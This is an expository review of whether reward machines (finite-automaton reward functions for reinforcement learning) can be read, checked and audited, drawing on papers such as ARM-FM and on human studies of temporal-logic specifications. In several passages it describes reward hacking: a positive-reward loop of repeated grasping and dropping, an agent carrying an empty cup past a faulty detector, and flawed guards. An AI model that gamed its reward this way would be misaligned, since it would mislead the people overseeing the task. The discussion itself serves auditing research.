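# Can a Reward Function Written as an Automaton Be Inspected and Audited?

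## Reward machines and the argument that they can be audited

A reward machine is a finite automaton that computes the reward for a reinforcement learning agent. It has a fixed number of states and moves between them when certain events occur in the agent's environment. Each move gives the agent a numerical reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced reward machines in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* to help agents learn faster. Several research groups now also recommend them because a person can read one as a diagram and software can check it. Inferring what an agent will do from the reward machine used to train it takes more steps than it appears to, and each step needs its own evidence.

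### Rewards that depend on the past

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a new state and a numerical reward. The standard model is a Markov decision process, a tuple ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩, where S is the set of environment states, A is the set of actions, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function r assigns a number to each step (s, a, s′).

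The agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. It is the thing that training changes. Training aims at a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number above 0 and at most 1, sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the fourth step is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, at the start. The same reward on the tenth step is worth about 0.39, so a quicker route scores higher.

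A reward function of this form depends only on the current step, which doesn't work for many tasks. If the task is "bring coffee to the office", the agent should be rewarded for entering the office only if it picked up coffee earlier, but the step of entering looks the same either way. Rewards that depend on the history and not just the present state are called non-Markovian. A reward machine adds the memory needed to compute them.

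### The coffee-delivery machine

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, a longer treatment that reached its journal in 2022, define a simple reward machine over a set P of events. An event is a named yes-or-no fact about a step in the environment, such as "coffee picked up". The machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the one in which the machine starts.
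- F is a set of terminal states, which end the episode.
- δᵤ : U × 2ᴾ → U ∪ F is the transition function. It takes the current machine state and the set of events that are true at this step, and returns the next machine state. (2ᴾ stands for all the possible sets of events.)
- δᵣ : U × 2ᴾ → ℝ takes the same two inputs and returns the reward.

The machine receives its input from a separate labelling function, L : S × A × S → 2ᴾ, not directly from the environment. This function maps each step to the set of events that are true at that step. The sequence of these sets over an episode is the label trace.

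These machines are called "simple" because they output numbers. In the general definition, each machine state outputs a reward function, which calculates the number from the environment state and the action. Toro Icarte and colleagues need the general kind for a simulated cheetah-like robot, whose reward includes a small penalty at every step for applying large forces to its joints.

The running example is an office drawn as a grid. The agent moves one square at a time in four directions. Some squares hold coffee, one is the office, and some hold decorations, which the agent breaks by stepping on them. The task is to deliver coffee to the office without breaking anything, and the reward machine for this task needs two working states and an end state.

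| Machine state | Events at this step | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | neither coffee nor decoration | u₀ | 0 |
| u₀ | coffee, no decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | decoration | end | 0 |
| u₁ (has coffee) | neither office nor decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | office, no decoration | end | 1 |
| u₁ | decoration | end | 0 |

In a diagram, the machine states are circles and each row of the table is an arrow. The condition on an arrow is called its guard.

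Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, trace a successful run in this gridworld. The agent starts next to the coffee, steps left onto it, steps back to the right, and goes down twice, into the office. Counting the starting square, the label trace is

⟨{ }, {coffee}, { }, { }, {office}⟩.

The machine begins in u₀. The first label is empty and leaves it there, and the second moves it to u₁. The third and fourth labels are empty and change nothing. The fifth moves it to the terminal state and gives a reward of 1.

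Suppose the agent fetches the coffee and then steps on a decoration, producing the label sequence ⟨{ }, {coffee}, { }, {decoration}⟩. The machine reaches u₁ as before, the decoration label ends the episode, and every reward is 0. An agent that visits the office before getting the coffee loses only time, because no arrow out of u₀ depends on the office.

Each pair of machine state and label leads to exactly one next state, so a label trace determines the machine's whole path and every reward on it. This determinism is a large part of the machine's appeal to anyone who wants to inspect it. The agent chooses its actions based on both the environment state s and the machine state u, so its policy becomes π(a | s, u). For example, it can turn one way in a corridor before it has coffee and the other way afterwards.

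### Visible to the agent, readable for people

Toro Icarte and colleagues invented reward machines to show the reward function to the agent. They reasoned that someone has to program the reward function anyway, so there is little point in hiding the program from the agent and making it discover the rewards by trial and error. In 2018 they wrote of exposing the structure of the reward "to the learner", and they kept that aim in the longer paper.

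The gain comes from reusing experience. Suppose the agent enters the office before it has any coffee. An ordinary learner learns only that going to the office doesn't help it find coffee. An agent with access to the machine can also calculate that the same step would have earned 1 in u₁, so it starts learning the way to the office before it has ever carried anything there. On the cheetah-like robot, which had to run back and forth between two points, agents that reused experience completed nine laps on average by the end of training. Toro Icarte and colleagues ran the standard method on the same task for 30 million steps, and it did no better than chance.

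These learning methods do not require a human reader. If "coffee" were renamed "x17" and "office" were renamed "x18" throughout, the methods would perform exactly as before, but a person looking at the diagram could no longer tell what the task was. A designer may forget to penalise a side effect, and an agent may find unintended ways to collect reward. The longer paper states that reward machines in general "do not address this problem".

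Later papers, mostly in their introductions and background sections, freely make the further claim that people can read reward machines. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) credits reward machines with "expressive and interpretable specifications", and *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same words. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists finite state machines among the interpretable forms of reward function. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) present an algorithm that can also learn the machine from experience, and they hold that the resulting machine gives the user a step-by-step explanation of the task.

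Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, go further and call reward machines "inherently more structured and verifiable than monolithic reward functions". They cite the longer paper by Toro Icarte and colleagues, whose experiments measure learning speed and the quality of the learned policies. In ARM-FM, one AI model writes the machine and the code for its event detectors from a task description, a second model criticises the draft, and a person may approve or correct the result. Readability matters in such a system because a person could catch a mistake during that optional review.

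*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) moves quickly from what a reward machine exposes to an agent to what a human can interpret, and then from the reward to the policy. It first observes that reward machines expose the structure of a reward, then says that rules and logical templates make the reward function more interpretable. It then claims that its own rewards, which are weighted sums of features that people understand, make the learned policies more interpretable, although a policy is a different object from the reward used to train it.

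The boldest claim comes from Alechina and Logan's *Lecture 2*, a set of teaching slides from Utrecht University. They write on an early slide that generating rewards from a specification in a logical language makes the agent's behaviour easier to explain and "guarantees that the agent's policy conforms to specification". Eight slides later, they make a narrower claim about machines that are derived from a formula of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time such as "always" and "eventually", and that give a non-zero reward only when the task ends. Any *optimal* policy for such a machine satisfies the formula, if the formula can be satisfied at all. This result covers only optimal policies, and nothing in the machine certifies that training has produced one.

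### What "interpretable" has to cover

At least four different achievements are in play in these claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A person can *read* a machine if they can tell from its states and guards what reward each sequence of events earns. A reader of the coffee machine can see that breaking a decoration ends the episode with a reward of 0, which is no worse than never delivering anything. Alechina and Logan draw a machine for a similar task, with mail as well as coffee, in which breaking a decoration earns minus infinity. The two diagrams look much alike, but the difference in reward could matter a good deal.

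*Checking* a reward means answering a definite question about it for every possible sequence of events. For example, Toro Icarte and colleagues describe the 2018 version of the coffee machine as giving a reward of 1 if and only if the agent delivers coffee without breaking a decoration. But the guard on its rewarding arrow requires only "office", so a label containing both "office" and "decoration" would also earn the 1. The later version adds "no decoration" to the guard. In the map they used, each marked square carries a single mark, so the flaw could never have shown up in an agent's conduct. A casual reader could easily miss it, but an exhaustive search finds it at once.

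The diagram is not enough to explain an agent's behaviour, because it does not show the policy. The explanation "the agent turned left because it does not have coffee yet" refers to the machine state, but it is a claim about the policy.

To *audit* an agent is to establish what it does in its environment well enough to make a decision, such as whether to deploy it. In a machine audit, the auditor reads or checks only the reward machine, while in a behaviour audit, they examine what the trained agent does. An auditor can carry out a machine audit before any agent exists, and a behaviour audit on an agent that never had a reward machine.

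### The audit argument

The argument is that a machine audit can replace much of a behaviour audit. This is appealing because a machine audit takes less work and, where software does the checking, is exhaustive. None of the works above sets out the argument in full, so the version below is a reconstruction, with the premises that the conclusion seems to need.

1. The machine contains the whole content of the reward.
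2. People who read the machine read it correctly.
3. Software can check the machine's properties.
4. The labelling function detects events correctly.
5. Everything that matters is an event.
6. The trained agent does what the machine rewards.

Therefore, reading and checking the machine establishes what the agent will do, in every respect that matters.

Premises 1 to 3 concern the machine and its readers. If they hold and the others fail, the audit is still worthwhile, because an auditor can say what reward any label trace earns. Premise 1 is plausible for the coffee machine, whose outputs are six numbers, but less so for a general reward machine with an entire reward function inside each state. Premises 2 and 3 partly compensate for each other, because model checking (an automatic search that proves a property for every run of a finite model or returns a run that violates it) can catch what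 a reader overlooks. However, someone still has to write down the property to be checked and understand it.

The other three premises connect the diagram to the world. Premise 4 is that the label trace accurately records the episode. Toro Icarte and colleagues openly assume this, and concede that perfect detectors are "unrealistic in many real world problems". Premise 5 is that the record is complete enough. If the agent soaks the carpet on its way to the office and no event stands for a wet carpet, the machine still outputs 1. Premise 6 is the only one about the trained agent. Without it, an auditor can determine from even a flawless machine only what would earn a reward, not whether the agent has learned to earn it.

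The premises also do not fail independently. Suppose the coffee detector responds to any brown cup. An agent that carries an empty brown cup to the office collects its reward of 1, and the machine registers the task as done. Better training would only make the agent do this more reliably, so when the detector is faulty, satisfying premise 6 adds to the problem.

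## What a reward machine shows and what it can leave hidden

The audit argument assumes that the machine contains the whole content of the reward. This is nearly true of the coffee machine, because its guards are short and anyone with a map of the office can tell what its events mean. But the definition of a reward machine doesn't require short guards or events that are easy to interpret, and a machine without either can look just as tidy.

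### What the diagram exposes

The diagram clearly shows the order of the task's steps. In the coffee machine, the only arrow that gives a reward leaves u₁, and the only way into u₁ is to pick up coffee. The diagram shows branching just as clearly. Toro Icarte and colleagues draw a machine for delivering both coffee and mail, with four working states: nothing fetched, only coffee, only mail, and both. Two paths lead from the first of these states to the last, one for each order of fetching, and the agent may take whichever is shorter from where it stands.

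Repetition appears as a loop. A patrol through rooms A, B, C and D, repeated over and over, becomes a ring of four states with no terminal state. Failure appears as an arrow that ends the episode without a reward, like the arrows for broken decorations. Each arrow of a simple machine is labeled with its reward, so a reader can add up the rewards along any path or loop. A loop with a positive total deserves suspicion, since an agent might repeat it forever and never finish the task.

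The diagram also shows the limits of the machine's memory. Apart from what the environment itself records, only the active machine state carries information about the past that can affect the reward. If two histories end in the same environment state and the same machine state, identical steps from then on earn identical rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues explain that the reward can therefore distinguish only histories that a finite automaton can tell apart, so no reward machine can count without limit how often the agent has visited a place.

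These are advantages over a reward written in ordinary code, where a reader would have to trace variables to recover the same structure. But they all concern how the reward depends on the past, and much of what matters in a reward may not depend on it.

### One circle for any ordinary reward

A single machine state is enough to express any reward function that depends only on the current step, as Toro Icarte and colleagues point out. The construction takes one line. Let r(s, a, s′) be the reward function, and define a general reward machine with

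U = {u₀}, F = ∅, δᵤ(u₀, σ) = u₀ for every label σ, and δᵣ(u₀) = r.

The machine stays in its initial state, u₀, and outputs the function r at every step. Its diagram is one circle with one arrow from the circle back to itself.

The function r can be anything, including a neural network with billions of weights, trained on human ratings, that nobody knows how to interpret. The diagram would still be legible, but it would look exactly like the diagram of a machine whose reward is always zero. So a reward can be a reward machine whether or not a person can understand it. Any readability in the reward comes from further restrictions the designer chose to accept.

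Allowing only simple machines, which output numbers, rules out the construction above. But if the environment has finitely many states and actions, a designer can get round this restriction by defining a separate event for every combination (s, a, s′) and drawing a separate arrow for each. The result is a simple reward machine with one state, but it is also a lookup table that is hard to read. For a grid of 16 squares with four actions, there are 16 × 4 × 16 = 1,024 combinations, although most of them are impossible moves.

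### Where the rest of the reward can be

The reward's content can be inside a machine state, as in the one-circle construction. The cheetah-like robot's penalty for large forces is a mild example. Reward can also come from outside the machine. In ARM-FM, the system in which language models write the machine, Creus Castanver and colleagues train the agent on the sum of the machine's reward and the environment's own reward. Their environments mostly give reward only for finishing the task, so a reader of the machine misses little. If the environment's reward were richer, an auditor would need to see it as well as the machine.

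Guards can also hide complexity, because each one takes up a single arrow however complicated it is. With n events there are 2ⁿ possible labels, and a guard can pick out any subset of them. Five events give 32 labels and 2³², or more than four billion, possible guards. The flaw in the 2018 coffee machine was one condition missing from a one-word guard. A guard that combines a dozen events with "and", "or" and "not" offers many more chances for such a mistake.

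Errors in a reward machine are hardest to see in the detectors, the code that decides whether each named event is true. One of the ARM-FM machines, for a task with two locked doors, has an event called "entered_goal_room" that is true when the agent's horizontal coordinate is less than 5. The name is accurate on a map whose goal room fills the five leftmost columns. If the goal room were elsewhere, the event would become true in the wrong place, but the diagram would look the same.

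In that case a reader who opens the code can find the condition in seconds. Creus Castanver and colleagues note that their framework also accepts detectors that are queries to another AI model, and these have no line of code that states the condition. In the extreme case, a machine could give a reward of 1 whenever the event "good step" occurs and use a neural network to classify which steps are good. Even if the network made no mistakes, the guard would contain only the words "good step", and everything that determines the reward would be inside the network.

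Designers can move content between these places, so a small diagram doesn't necessarily mean the reward is simple. Suppose the environment state already records what the agent is carrying. The coffee task then needs only one working state but a longer event definition, because the event "in the office with coffee" now includes the information that u₁ stored.

### How machines grow

Diagrams also become harder to read as tasks combine. When two machines run side by side, each state of the combined machine is a pair of states, one from each machine, so the combined machine can have as many states as the product of their state counts. Three machines with 3, 4 and 5 states combine into one with up to 60.

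The coffee-and-mail task is a small example of this. Each item is either fetched or not, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 working states. Adding a newspaper makes 8. Ten items that can be fetched in any order require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and redrawing the machine can't reduce that number, because each set of fetched items leaves a different set still to fetch.

A designer can keep the small machines separate, so that a person can read ten diagrams of two states each, but conflicts between the machines then become hard to see. Suppose one machine ends the episode when the agent enters the mail room, and another requires the agent to fetch mail. Each looks sensible by itself, but the agent can never complete the task, and this is visible only in the combined machine.

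### Different payments, same behaviour

The reward values in a reward machine can be misleading even when all of them are visible, because many different reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour, and some of them look nothing like the task.

The best-known way to produce such variants is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward r with

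r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode, the added terms cancel in pairs. For example, the γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, after discounting. If terminal states have a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

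The same method works on machine states. If Φ is −1 in both u₀ and u₁ and 0 at the end, with γ = 0.9, the coffee machine's rewards change as follows.

| Step | Original reward | Rewritten reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in u₀ or in u₁ | 0 | 0.1 |
| Pick up coffee (u₀ to u₁) | 0 | 0.1 |
| Break a decoration | 0 | 1 |
| Deliver the coffee | 1 | 2 |

The rewards in the right-hand column give every course of action a total exactly 1 higher than the original machine does, so the best policy is still to deliver the coffee as quickly as possible. An agent that breaks a decoration on its first step collects a total of 1, and so does an agent that wanders harmlessly for ever, because 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 1. An agent that delivers the coffee on its fourth step collects 1.729, compared with 0.729 from the original machine. Someone who read only the right-hand column might well conclude that the designer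 wanted the decorations broken.

A reader can understand each reward in a reward machine correctly and still misjudge what behavior the machine encourages, because that depends on how total rewards compare across whole courses of action. Those totals depend on the discount factor, which usually isn't in the diagram.

The freedom to rewrite a reward can also help the reader. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, proposed searching through all the shaped versions of a reward for the easiest to read and displaying it. They tried two kinds of numerical proxies for readability. One favours sparse rewards, which are close to zero on most steps, by minimising the average of |r| or of log(1 + |r|). The other favours smooth rewards, which change little from one step to the next. A small neural network or a table represents the potential, and the search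 adjusts it by gradient descent. The original reward can be a black box, since the method only needs to query it.

They tested this on a 10 × 10 grid where the true reward was 1 on a goal square in the corner and 0 elsewhere. They then disguised the reward with potentials based on the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, or random numbers. The disguised versions were hard to interpret when plotted, especially the random one. In each case, the search recovered a reward close to the original.

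Rewriting helped less with rewards that an algorithm had learned from demonstrations or from comparisons between pairs of behaviours. On the grid, both kinds remained noisy and hard to understand, although the goal square tended to stand out a little more in the rewards learned from comparisons. On mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill, the rewritten rewards were clearly simpler but still noisy. Jenner and Gleave checked that their method could strip the shaping from the true reward on this task, so they attribute the remaining noise to real errors in what the algorithm had learned. If they are right, the noise is useful to an auditor.

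The potential shaping that Jenner and Gleave use preserves the optimal policy but can make it easier or harder to learn. This matters for audits because an agent trained on the original reward may behave differently from one trained on the readable version. Jenner and Gleave also judged readability from plots and did not test whether other people understood the rewritten rewards better.

### Reward trees

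Decision trees are an alternative to reward machines and make a different part of the reward readable. A reward tree applies a series of tests to the current step, such as whether the altitude is below 50, and each sequence of results leads to a leaf with a fixed reward. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) learned reward trees for a simulated aircraft that had to manoeuvre around a second one. The algorithm built the trees from 1,000 comparisons between pairs of flights. A program with a known reward function made the comparisons in place of a human, so Bewley and colleagues could check the trees against that function.

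Trees of about 20 leaves came close to neural networks. The measure was how much performance the aircraft lost compared with direct access to the true reward, as a fraction of the loss from flying at random. On the three tasks the median loss was 12%, 4% and 5% with trees, and 0%, −3% and 1% with neural networks. (A negative loss means that the learned reward worked better than the true one.)

Bewley and colleagues then read one tree of 17 leaves in detail. Its altitude limit of 50 was exactly right, but the lowest distance threshold in the tree was 43.3, well above the ideal distance of 20 between the aircraft. The tree also used features that were not part of the true reward. One leaf gave a high reward to a situation that didn't merit it, and they traced the error to a single moment in one flight. The aircraft still flew well under this reward, so its behaviour alone would have been a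 poor guide to these faults.

A reward tree has no memory, so it can't express "coffee first, then the office" unless the environment state records whether the agent has already got the coffee. But its thresholds are visible, whereas a reward machine's are typically inside the event detectors. The two forms could be combined fairly naturally, with a tree replacing the opaque function inside a machine state or the opaque detector behind an event name.

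### Machines inferred from data

The reward machines discussed so far had a designer who knew what each state was for. An algorithm can also construct a reward machine from recorded behaviour, in which case nobody has decided what its states mean.

In *Symbolic Task Inference in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues describe DeepSynth, a method that works this way. The agent explores, and the labelling function turns its exploration into label traces. The algorithm then looks for the smallest automaton that can produce those traces. It writes this problem as logical constraints and passes them to a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy them all. It starts with one state and adds another each time the solver fails.

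Without a further constraint, this search would immediately succeed with the one-circle machine, because an automaton with one state and a loop for every label can produce any trace. To exclude it, the algorithm lists all label sequences of some short length l that the candidate automaton allows but the recorded traces do not contain. It then forbids those sequences and searches again. A larger l makes the automaton follow the recorded data more closely.

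A missing arrow in a hand-drawn machine usually means that the designer ruled something out, but in an automaton from DeepSynth it may only mean that the agent never tried it. The shape of the diagram also depends on l, which the user sets. Hasanbeig and colleagues call their automata human-interpretable, but their main result is that, on tasks such as the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the method needed about a hundredth of the training iterations that deep reinforcement learning needs by itself.

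The algorithm numbers the states from 1 to N, so a reader has to work out from the events leading into and out of state 3, for example, that it means "has the key". This is feasible for a small automaton with well-named events, but nothing in the algorithm confirms the reader's interpretation.

In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) work out exactly how much of a reward machine can be recovered from an agent's behaviour without seeing any rewards. They assume that an observer knows the environment and the labels, and sees how likely the agent is to take each action in each environment state after each label history. They also assume that the agent is optimal for a hidden reward machine plus a bonus for varied behaviour, so it tries every action now and then.

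The inference uses cases where the agent acts differently in the same environment state. Suppose an agent on patrol is in the same square twice, and heads for room B one time and room C the other. The environment state is the same, so the machine state must differ. Each such pair of histories therefore adds the constraint that the two must lead to different machine states. A SAT solver finds the smallest machine that satisfies all these constraints, and a further step finds rewards that would make the observed behaviour optimal.

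Shehab and colleagues call two machines policy-equivalent in a given environment if their optimal policies produce the same behaviour after every label history. They prove that their algorithm always recovers a machine that is policy-equivalent to the hidden one if the observer sees behaviour for histories up to length |S| × u², where |S| is the number of environment states and u is an upper bound on the number of machine states. For a patrol of four rooms on a 16-square grid, this length is 16 × 4² = 256 labels, but in practice histories of up to 6 labels were enough. The solver returned six copies of the same machine, one for each way of numbering its three non-initial states.

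Observing an agent's behaviour can identify its reward machine only up to policy equivalence. For example, the two coffee machines in the table above lead to the same behaviour, so no observer could tell whether the agent's machine gives a reward of 0 or 1 for breaking a decoration.

The machines can differ in structure as well as in rewards. In another example, a robot has to stack blocks into one arrangement and then a second, while avoiding a forbidden one. If it succeeds, the machine enters a goal state that gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If it passes through the forbidden arrangement, it receives a reward of 0.2 and the machine enters a trap state that gives no reward after that. The robot's actions no longer affect its reward in either state, so it moves at random and its behaviour is the same in both.

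When Shehab and colleagues allowed four machine states, the true number, more than 1,000 machines fitted the behaviour. When they allowed only three, just one machine fitted, not counting copies with the states renumbered. It had no separate state for failure, so an auditor given this machine, the smallest and most readable, would not learn from its states that the designer regarded one of the two outcomes as a disaster.

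A follow-up, *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026), takes away the event names too. Its algorithm infers both the machine and the labelling function from only the sequence of environment states and the agent's behaviour. In one test, a robot on a 4 × 4 warehouse grid moves between a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone of four squares. With histories of up to three steps, more than 150,000 combinations of machine and labelling function fitted the data. With nine steps, only 12 did, and they differed only in numbering.

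This inference is impressive, but it explains little. The algorithm correctly gives the four dangerous squares a label of their own, but it can't supply the word "danger". A person could look up the squares and add the name, using their knowledge of the warehouse as well as the machine.

### Machines written by language models

Language models seem to solve the problem of names, because they write machines whose states and events are described in ordinary English. ARM-FM is the most developed example. A generator model receives a description of the task and the environment, and must write a compact machine in a fixed text format, with intermediate rewards that guide the agent towards the goal. A critic model is then told to check the draft for unreachable states, unintended loops, missing edge cases and reward sizes that would allow reward hacking (collecting reward without doing the task).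 The critic either replies "no changes needed" or lists fixes, and the cycle repeats for a set number of rounds. Similar prompts produce and review the code for the event detectors. A person can replace the critic in any round.

Creus Castanver and colleagues report what people contributed for each of seven groups of tasks. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote the machines for all of them except a set of 1,000 small puzzle tasks. In four groups, nobody changed anything. In another, the machine had no arrow for an agent that drops a key after picking it up, and a person asked for one. In a sixth, the rewards were too sparse, and a person suggested rewarding the agent for passing through doors or entering new rooms. The last group contained simulated robot arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. With the original rewards, the arm settled into grasping the object without moving it anywhere, so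 a person rescaled the rewards.

That last correction came from a behaviour audit, since it responded to what the trained arm did. Reading the machine might have revealed more. The published Meta-World machine gives a reward of 0.20 when the gripper comes near the object and 0.40 when it grasps the object, and subtracts 0.40 when the object is dropped. Dropping the object also returns the machine to its initial state, where the gripper can earn the 0.20 again. Each round of approaching, grasping and dropping earns a net 0.20. Completing the task properly earns 2.90, so fifteen rounds of dropping the object would earn slightly more without discounting.

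This matters because Creus Castanver and colleagues offer a proof that their rewards preserve the optimal policy of the original task. The proof assumes that no loop in the machine has a positive total. They state that all the machines in their experiments satisfy this, but the published Meta-World machine has a loop that violates it. The agents it trained still outperformed agents without a machine on most of the tasks, so the loop evidently didn't ruin the training. Adding three of the machine's reward values is enough to find the problem, but the generator, the critic and a person editing those values all missed it.

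The same machine's list of arrows also doesn't show which arrow applies when two events are true at once. This can happen in the initial state, because a gripper that holds an object is also near it, and the two events lead to different states with different rewards. The choice depends on the order in which the software tests the events.

The machine for Craftium, an environment similar to *Minecraft*, has a more basic fault. The agent must collect wood, stone, iron and a diamond, and the machine advances one state for each. But the published list of rewards attaches all four rewards to the move out of the initial state. Read literally, the machine gives a reward of 0.25 for wood and nothing for the later items. Since the agent did learn the whole sequence, the training software probably rewarded the later steps too, in which case the published machine differs slightly from the one that ran.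 An auditor has to confirm that the published machine matches the running program before relying on it.

These faults partly support the case for reward machines, because it took only a moment to find a positive loop that would be a research project to find in a neural network. They also show that people don't always read a reward machine carefully, even though its format is readable.

For the 1,000 puzzle tasks, Creus Castanver and colleagues had several openly available language models write the machines, with no human involvement. Another language model, from the Qwen3 family, judged whether the results were correct. Larger models did better, and Qwen3-32B was among the most reliable. Some models were better at one half of the job. Mistral-Small, for example, wrote sound machine structures more often than sound detector code. These judgements are hard to weigh because, although the judge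 had not written any of the machines, it belonged to the same family as one of the best-rated models and had no reference solutions that would reveal its mistakes.

Two papers from 2026 measure accuracy against known answers. *Beyond Memorization* (Shelat, Raval and colleagues, 2026) tests how well three models build deterministic finite automata, which are like reward machines except that they accept or reject a sequence instead of assigning rewards. Some problems came from textbooks and university courses. The researchers also created 180 new ones, writing 60 by hand and generating 120 from random automata. To check an answer, they ran it on every sequence of up to six symbols and on 2,000 longer ones, and at least two people also inspected it.

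| Model | Questions about automata theory | Familiar problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 84.2% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 85.0% | 29.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 89.5% | 59.1% |

One pair of problems illustrates the drop. All three models could build an automaton for sequences in which the third symbol from the end is "a", but none succeeded when the fourth symbol from the end had to be "a" and "bb" could not appear before any "a".

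Asking the models to reason step by step made their answers slightly worse. Having them explore four standard construction methods raised Gemini's score to 54%, but GPT-5.1 gained only about three points. Shelat and colleagues also gave hints after wrong answers, starting with sequences the automaton had misclassified and ending with the exact location of the error. With these hints, the models solved all the easy problems, but 39% to 54% of the hardest ones, depending on the model, were still unsolved after the last hint.

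These models date from 2025 and stronger ones have since replaced them, so the percentages are probably out of date. The hardest problems also needed automata with 13 or more states, while the ARM-FM machines have between four and six. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks still carries over to reward machines. Fetching a key and opening a door is a familiar pattern, but a company that wants a machine for its own unusual process is closer to the last column of the table. Its reviewers should expect wrong drafts that look much like right ones.

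In *Structure- and Event-Driven Frameworks for State Machine Modeling with Large Language Models*, Abdulkarim, Boyd and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of a state machine language models get wrong. They had models turn plain-English descriptions of devices such as a dishwasher and a chess clock into the state diagrams that software engineers use, then compared the results with expert solutions. They scored each type of element by F1, which combines the share of correct elements the model found with the share of its own elements that were correct. A perfect score is 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.90 on states and 0.75 on the transitions between them. GPT-4o scored only 0.23 on guards, the conditions that must hold for a transition to happen.

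The test was small, with eight descriptions and one person grading each method, and both models are now old. The grading was also strict, since a guard on a wrong transition counted as wrong even if its condition was sensible. Still, the pattern of errors makes a reviewer's job harder. The models were right most often about the circles, which people take in at a glance, and the errors were concentrated in the conditions written in small print along the arrows.

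## Whether people can read and check formal task descriptions

The audit argument assumes that people read a machine correctly, including the conditions on its arrows. Temporal logic researchers have long assumed the same about their formulas, and until recently hardly any had tested the assumption.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, searched a large database for papers on temporal logic from 2012 to 2022 that used the words "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that people could interpret formal specifications. Three of the 25 cited social science in support, and none reported an experiment in which anyone except its own authors read the specifications. One query in one database will miss some work, but this result suggests such experiments were rare.

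### Checking a specification against every run

Siu and colleagues then ran an experiment of this kind with 62 adults. Most were volunteers from the general public, and 13 were familiar with formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses logic to specify and check systems. The participants judged specifications for a capture-the-flag game on a grid. The blue team wins if it reaches the flag and brings it home while avoiding the red agents, which never move.

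The specifications were written in signal temporal logic, which can set limits on measured quantities within a time window. For example, G[0,20](distance to red > 1) means that blue stays more than one square from red at every step from 0 to 20. F[0,20](at flag) means that blue is at the flag at some step in the same window.

Participants saw a map and a specification and chose one of three answers. The specification was valid if every plan that satisfied it won the game, and invalid if no plan could satisfy it or if some plan could satisfy it and still lose. The two constraints above would be invalid together, because blue could satisfy both by standing on the flag and never bringing it home. An auditor of a reward machine has much the same task, because they need to know whether everything that earns the reward is acceptable.

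Each participant judged 30 of 60 cases. Some cases showed the raw formula, some an indented English translation, and some a decision tree. On average, participants answered 13.6 of the 30 correctly, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would score 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, more than the average participant.

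Participants tended to err towards approval. Most of their answers about valid specifications were right, but most of their answers about specifications that allowed blue to lose were wrong. Both differences were large. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Wrongful approval is the more dangerous error in an audit because it lets a bad specification into use, whereas wrongly rejecting a good one wastes some of the designer's time.

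The format made no detectable difference, although participants tended to prefer the English text. The experiment collected 62 × 30 = 1,860 judgements, roughly 620 per format, so a large advantage for one format would probably have shown up. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't explain most of the difficulty, since the English version had none. Longer specifications weren't detectably harder either, but even the longest had only 49 symbols.

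Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher (rank correlation 0.28). However, they were very confident in their answers whether or not they were right, and among the other participants the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers was too small to be useful. An expert reviewer's confidence in a specification is apparently poor evidence that it is correct.

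In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve these results with active learning, in which students work on examples instead of only reading. They recruited 55 adults and used a simpler game, in which blue has to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red piece. Each participant judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. With two possible answers, guessing scores 50% on average, so the results are not directly comparable with the earlier 45%.

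One group only gave its judgements. Before answering, the other two had to draw runs on the map that satisfied the specification, either three winning runs to answer "valid" or one losing run to answer "invalid". For one of these two groups, software rejected any run that broke the specification.

| Group | Correct answers (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% ± 13 | 20 minutes |
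| Drawing without feedback | 66% ± 16 | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% ± 16 | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the groups did not differ significantly. Because some participants gave up, each group had only 13 to 15 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a ten-point improvement. There was no sign of a large improvement, even though drawing roughly doubled the time people spent.

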